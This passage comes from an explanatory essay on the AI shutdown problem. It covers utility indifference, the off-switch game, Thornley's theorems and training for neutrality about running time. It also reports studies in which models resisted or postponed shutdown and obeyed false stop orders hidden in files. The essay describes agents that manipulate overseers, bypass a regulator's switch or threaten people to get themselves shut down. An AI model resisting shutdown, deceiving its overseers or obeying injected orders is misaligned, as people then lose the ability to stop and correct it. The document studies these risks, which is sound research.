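- preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, including in any new systems it creates.

An agent that always stops on command but talks its programmers out of giving the command would not meet this definition. Neither would one that stops but leaves a copy of itself running elsewhere.

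Programmers could try to make an agent accept shutdown by penalising deception and interference with the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues think this would be unsafe, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the penalty did not cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They prefer an agent that has no reason to resist.

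### Utility indifference and its faults

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first hint of betrayal. A clever system would try to take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong's solution is to make the system indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

The 2015 paper analyzes this problem for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal goal, *U*N, and a second goal, *U*S, that rewards it for shutting down after someone presses the button. The shutdown reward is hard to set. If the agent expects 10 from normal operation and only 4 from shutdown, it has a reason to prevent the press. If it expects 15 from shutdown, it has a reason to cause the press, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers.

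Utility indifference adds a correction to the shutdown reward, which depends on the agent's earlier action *a*:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*N if nobody presses the button, given *a*] − E[*U*S if somebody does, given *a*]

E stands for the expected value, or the average weighted by probability. In the example, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so both outcomes are worth 10. If the agent's prospects improve to 50, the correction rises to 46. The agent will therefore give up nothing to make a press more or less likely. It acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, until someone does, and then it shuts down.

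This last property causes two problems. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines halt when somebody presses the shutdown button would take slightly more work. The agent won't do it, however much damage runaway machines could cause, because the correction compensates it for anything it loses in a shutdown. It therefore fails the requirement to keep new systems under control.

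The agent can also gain by "managing the news". If it gets 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails, it expects 5 from just watching. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that cannot reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people press the button.

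Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a satisfactory solution, and *Human Control* (2023) also judged that utility indifference does not fully secure corrigibility. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down, which it would achieve by doing useful work. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn its developers about what it could do. However, it might threaten or harm people to make them shut it down. The paper argues that this danger is less serious than critics think, but it would still be a concern in a system that runs a waterworks.

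### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows a way to give an agent a positive reason to keep its off switch working. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

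Let *U* be the value of the action to the human. Acting yields E[*U*] and switching off yields 0. A rational human allows the action only when *U* is positive, so deferring to her yields E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the robot could get from the other two options. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1:

- acting yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7;
- switching off yields 0;
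- deferring yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The robot gains 2 by deferring because the human prevents the bad outcome. It has this reason to defer only because it knows less than she does about what she wants.

Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whatever the value of *U*, deferring yields 0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e*, or 9 − 11*e*. Deferring is then better than acting directly only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs less often when more is at stake. At one setting of their formula, she would wrongly stop the good action 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 2 per cent, and deferring would yield about 7.9. They also give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

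The robot also becomes less willing to defer as it grows more confident. If it puts the chance of the bad outcome at 1 per cent instead of 10, acting yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so it should defer only to somebody who is wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely certain should defer only to somebody who is never wrong.

This is the approach's main weakness, because a system can be confident and wrong. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that is uncertain how to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist when its programmers tried to stop it from drugging everyone. It would treat their protests as information about what satisfies people, without ever doubting that satisfaction was the right aim.

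An AI system may also have reason to avoid being stopped when it knows something its owner doesn't. An accounting agent might have read a contract that explains an odd-looking payment, while its owner sees only the payment and would sensibly block it. An agent that cares only about the result would do better not to ask for approval. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses such cases and finds that giving either side more information can increase or decrease how often the AI system defers to its owner. Better monitoring can therefore improve decisions without making the system more obedient.

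### When the owner and the authority judge differently

The game has only one human, whereas a shutdown order usually involves an authority and an owner who disagree. As an illustration rather than a result from the paper, suppose the robot serves its owner, with the same values for *U* as before, but a regulator controls the switch and judges by public safety. From the owner's point of view, every decision against her interests is an error, even when the regulator is right about the danger.

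If the regulator stops 30 per cent of the actions that would benefit the owner and allows 30 per cent of those that would harm her, deferring yields 9 − 3.3 = 5.7, while acting still yields 7. A robot loyal to its owner therefore has a reason to bypass the regulator's switch. A robot designed to serve the public interest as the regulator judges it would accept the stop, but might then resist the owner when she tried to restart it.

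Making a system uncertain about what people want therefore does not settle whose wishes it should follow. If a legislature wants AI systems to obey lawful stop orders even when their owners object, developers would do better to train that obedience as a separate requirement than to rely on the system's estimate of its owner's interests.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a more general approach in *The Shutdown Problem*. He looks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show why such an agent is difficult to design.

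The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent will try to bring about whichever outcome it prefers, pressed or unpressed. Suppose it values continued operation at 10 and shutdown at 4, and interfering would cut the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7 and interfering has one of 9.4, so it interferes. Thornley's proof relies on weaker conditions than such numbers, for example that the agent's preference between two options doesn't change when a third becomes available, and that it doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

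Thornley's next theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. His last theorem concerns patience, meaning how much the agent values later rewards. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a press later. In the example, an agent gains 2.4 by interfering. If the gain comes three steps later, an agent that discounts rewards by half at each step would give up at most 0.30 for it, but one that discounts them by 1 per cent would give up to 2.33. This is an uncomfortable trade-off for developers, who want patient agents for long projects.

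Thorstad objects that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told. An agent that cares about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running and still stop when asked. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that wants to avoid disasters should take it seriously. Such an agent would violate Thornley's condition about not minding interference.

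Thornley can reply that nobody knows how to train an agent to care reliably about what people want. If developers knew how, they would hardly need a shutdown button. Thorstad is right that the theorems do not by themselves show that an AI system would resist shutdown to continue with a catastrophe. But a shutdown law also has to work in smaller emergencies, and when the system has good reason to think the official is mistaken. Thorstad's argument is weakest in these cases, because an agent that stops only when a request convinces it is still deciding for itself whether to stop.

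### Agents that are neutral about when they stop

A developer who wants to be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone must be sure that the agent violates at least one of these theorems' conditions. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up the condition that the agent can compare every pair of outcomes. The proposed agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, it prefers earning £10 in a day to earning £5 in a day, but has no preference between working for a day and working for a week.

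Having no preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. Somebody who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one offers an extra pound, but somebody who can't rank a career in music against one in law may still be unable to choose after the law firm adds £1,000. An indifferent agent could start to resist shutdown as soon as staying on became slightly more attractive, but an agent with no preference between running times would not.

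Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent acts roughly as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. It compares plans by adding up their value for each possible running time, and ignores how likely each running time is. Suppose a shutdown might come after one day or after five:

| Plan | Value if it runs one day | Value if it runs five days | Chance of five days | Expected value | Sum used by Thornley's agent |
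|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Spend effort blocking it | 1 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 | 10 |

An ordinary agent, which maximises expected value, blocks the shutdown button, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because blocking it would make the agent worse off however long it runs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines his idea with the off-switch game. It treats the shutdown instruction as a separate part of the human's message to the machine, and requires preferences about the task and about shutdown to be independent of each other.

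*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers can train agents this way. The simple agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. In one grid, the agent could reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. The researchers wanted it to press the button half the time, and to collect the most valuable coin it could reach either way.

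They trained it over series of 32 runs and paid less for a running time that it had already chosen often. The reward for a coin of value *c* in run *i* was:

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ was 0.9, *a* is the number of earlier runs with the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in that time. Suppose an agent has chosen the longer length in all of its first four runs. In the fifth run, the best coin earns it 0.81 if it chooses the longer length again and 1.23 if it chooses the shorter one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random.

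Cullen and colleagues trained these agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality on a scale where 1 means an even split between two running times, and usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected in the time it had chosen. Agents trained with one method scored 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness, and those trained with a second method scored 0.77 and 0.75. Their usefulness was 11 and 18 per cent higher, respectively, than that of agents trained in the ordinary way, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

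In a single grid, a neutrality score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one running time about 79 per cent of the time, which is far from an even split. The language model came much closer to even, but it was only choosing among five written options. These experiments show that the training carries over to new puzzles of the same kind, but not yet that it would work on an agent with real tools and a reason to keep running.

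Thorstad also thinks the method reduces performance too much. The measure of usefulness compares an agent only with others that run for the same time, so it leaves out what the agent loses by stopping early. In the example grid, an ordinary agent always gets the coin worth 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If that coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral one would average 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but an agent would have to prefer longer runs to do well on it, which is what they were trying to prevent.

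How much this matters outside a grid depends on the agent's job. A delivery robot that was neutral about when it stopped might not recharge its battery unless its developer separately trained it to. That drawback would be easier to justify for an agent that can attack computer networks. A neutral agent might also build other agents that are not neutral, but it would not go to any trouble to hide them, so its overseers would have a fair chance of noticing.

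### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Tests have found that some leading models interfere with attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about the reason.

Thorstad describes the best-known study, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2 per cent.

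The evidence for self-preservation is that one model often resisted shutdown even after being told directly not to. But the models had a task to finish, and at first nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, clarified the instructions further for three leading models, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more strongly in that case.

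Unclear instructions therefore seem the better explanation for most of these results. This is only partly reassuring, because an official in an emergency may not have time to find wording that works. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a model's sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction would be grounds for an emergency order, whatever the cause.

In a larger study, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) examined whether being able to check who sent an order to stop affects how a model responds. They inserted these orders into recordings of agents at work, then asked seven models to continue from that point. They ran 63,000 tests, using 150 tasks and sessions, six kinds of order and ten positions in each recording. Each model could ask for a check of the order's digital signature before deciding how to respond.

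The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on software repairs, 3.6 per cent on command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on sessions recorded with real developers. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and another in which they hid a false order to stop in a file or query result that the model read. The results for command-line tasks were:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Obeyed a false order (out of 32) |
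|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that readily obeys its operator's orders to stop also tends to obey an impostor's if it cannot check who sent them. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine order but obeyed 26 of the 32 false ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false orders but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. A signature check greatly reduces this conflict, so a law that requires a kill switch should probably also require orders that an agent can verify.

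In the sessions with real developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 postponed a shutdown because it had finished its repair but not yet submitted it. On command-line tasks, models complained that the order looked suspicious in 39 per cent of failures and said that the task came first in 22 per cent. These stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

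The figures also overstate defiance somewhat. In 18.5 per cent of the classifiable failures in developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In most failures in the other two settings, the model carried on with its work. That is less alarming than sabotage, but an agent that keeps attacking a hospital after an order to stop does the same damage whether or not it intends to defy the order.

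### Whose instructions should prevail

Soares and colleagues wrote about "the programmers", as if the same people would build, run and own a system. The developer, operator and user of a commercial model are usually different parties, and they may give it conflicting instructions.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It generally gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators and then to users. The ranking isn't absolute. An operator may restrict Claude to booking lorries, but may not turn it against its users, and Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with. If these parties disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Anthropic bases this on its legal responsibility for Claude and does not claim to be wiser than others.

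The constitution lets Claude object to an instruction and refuse to take part, but not lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid retraining or shutdown. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put this kind of safety ahead of its wider ethical judgement, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of released models, which makes a shutdown less final.

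The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has a stricter "chain of command". OpenAI's rules that nobody else can override come first, followed by its other system-level instructions, then the operator's instructions (OpenAI calls operators "developers") and then the user's. Text in a web page or file has no authority of its own. The Model Spec also tells models not to adopt goals of their own, including self-preservation and avoiding shutdown.

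Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or that Anthropic's own processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, it should not resist shutdown or retraining. Claude should also refuse to help anybody, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power over a society. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or to undermine people's autonomy and participation in civic life, but it does not seem to have a comparable rule for stolen weights or misconduct inside OpenAI.

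Neither document includes governments in its ranking. In June, the Commerce Department gave its order to Anthropic, not to Claude. A minister who typed an order to stop into a chat window would have only the authority of a user. If a British minister had a data centre disconnected, under Anthropic's rule, Claude would only be expected not to interfere.

Under the constitution's rule, Claude should not resist even a wrongful shutdown, such as one by a thief or by an official abusing an emergency power. This is still better than letting a model resist orders it considers unjust, because the model might be mistaken and nobody could then stop it, whereas courts can correct an unjust shutdown afterwards. But the rule makes independent review of shutdown orders more important, since the model provides no check on them.

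These documents describe what the developers want, but training only partly achieves it. Fable 5's failures to stop when it could not verify the order show how differently a model can behave when its instructions leave room for doubt. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models, so the specialised versions it supplies to the Pentagon may follow other rules.

A developer's ranking of whose orders a model should follow may not last once somebody else holds the weights. The broker could retrain a downloaded model to take orders only from the broker's staff, as a sensible precaution against impostors. A criminal gang could do the same, and its agent would then fully accept being stopped or changed, but only by the gang.
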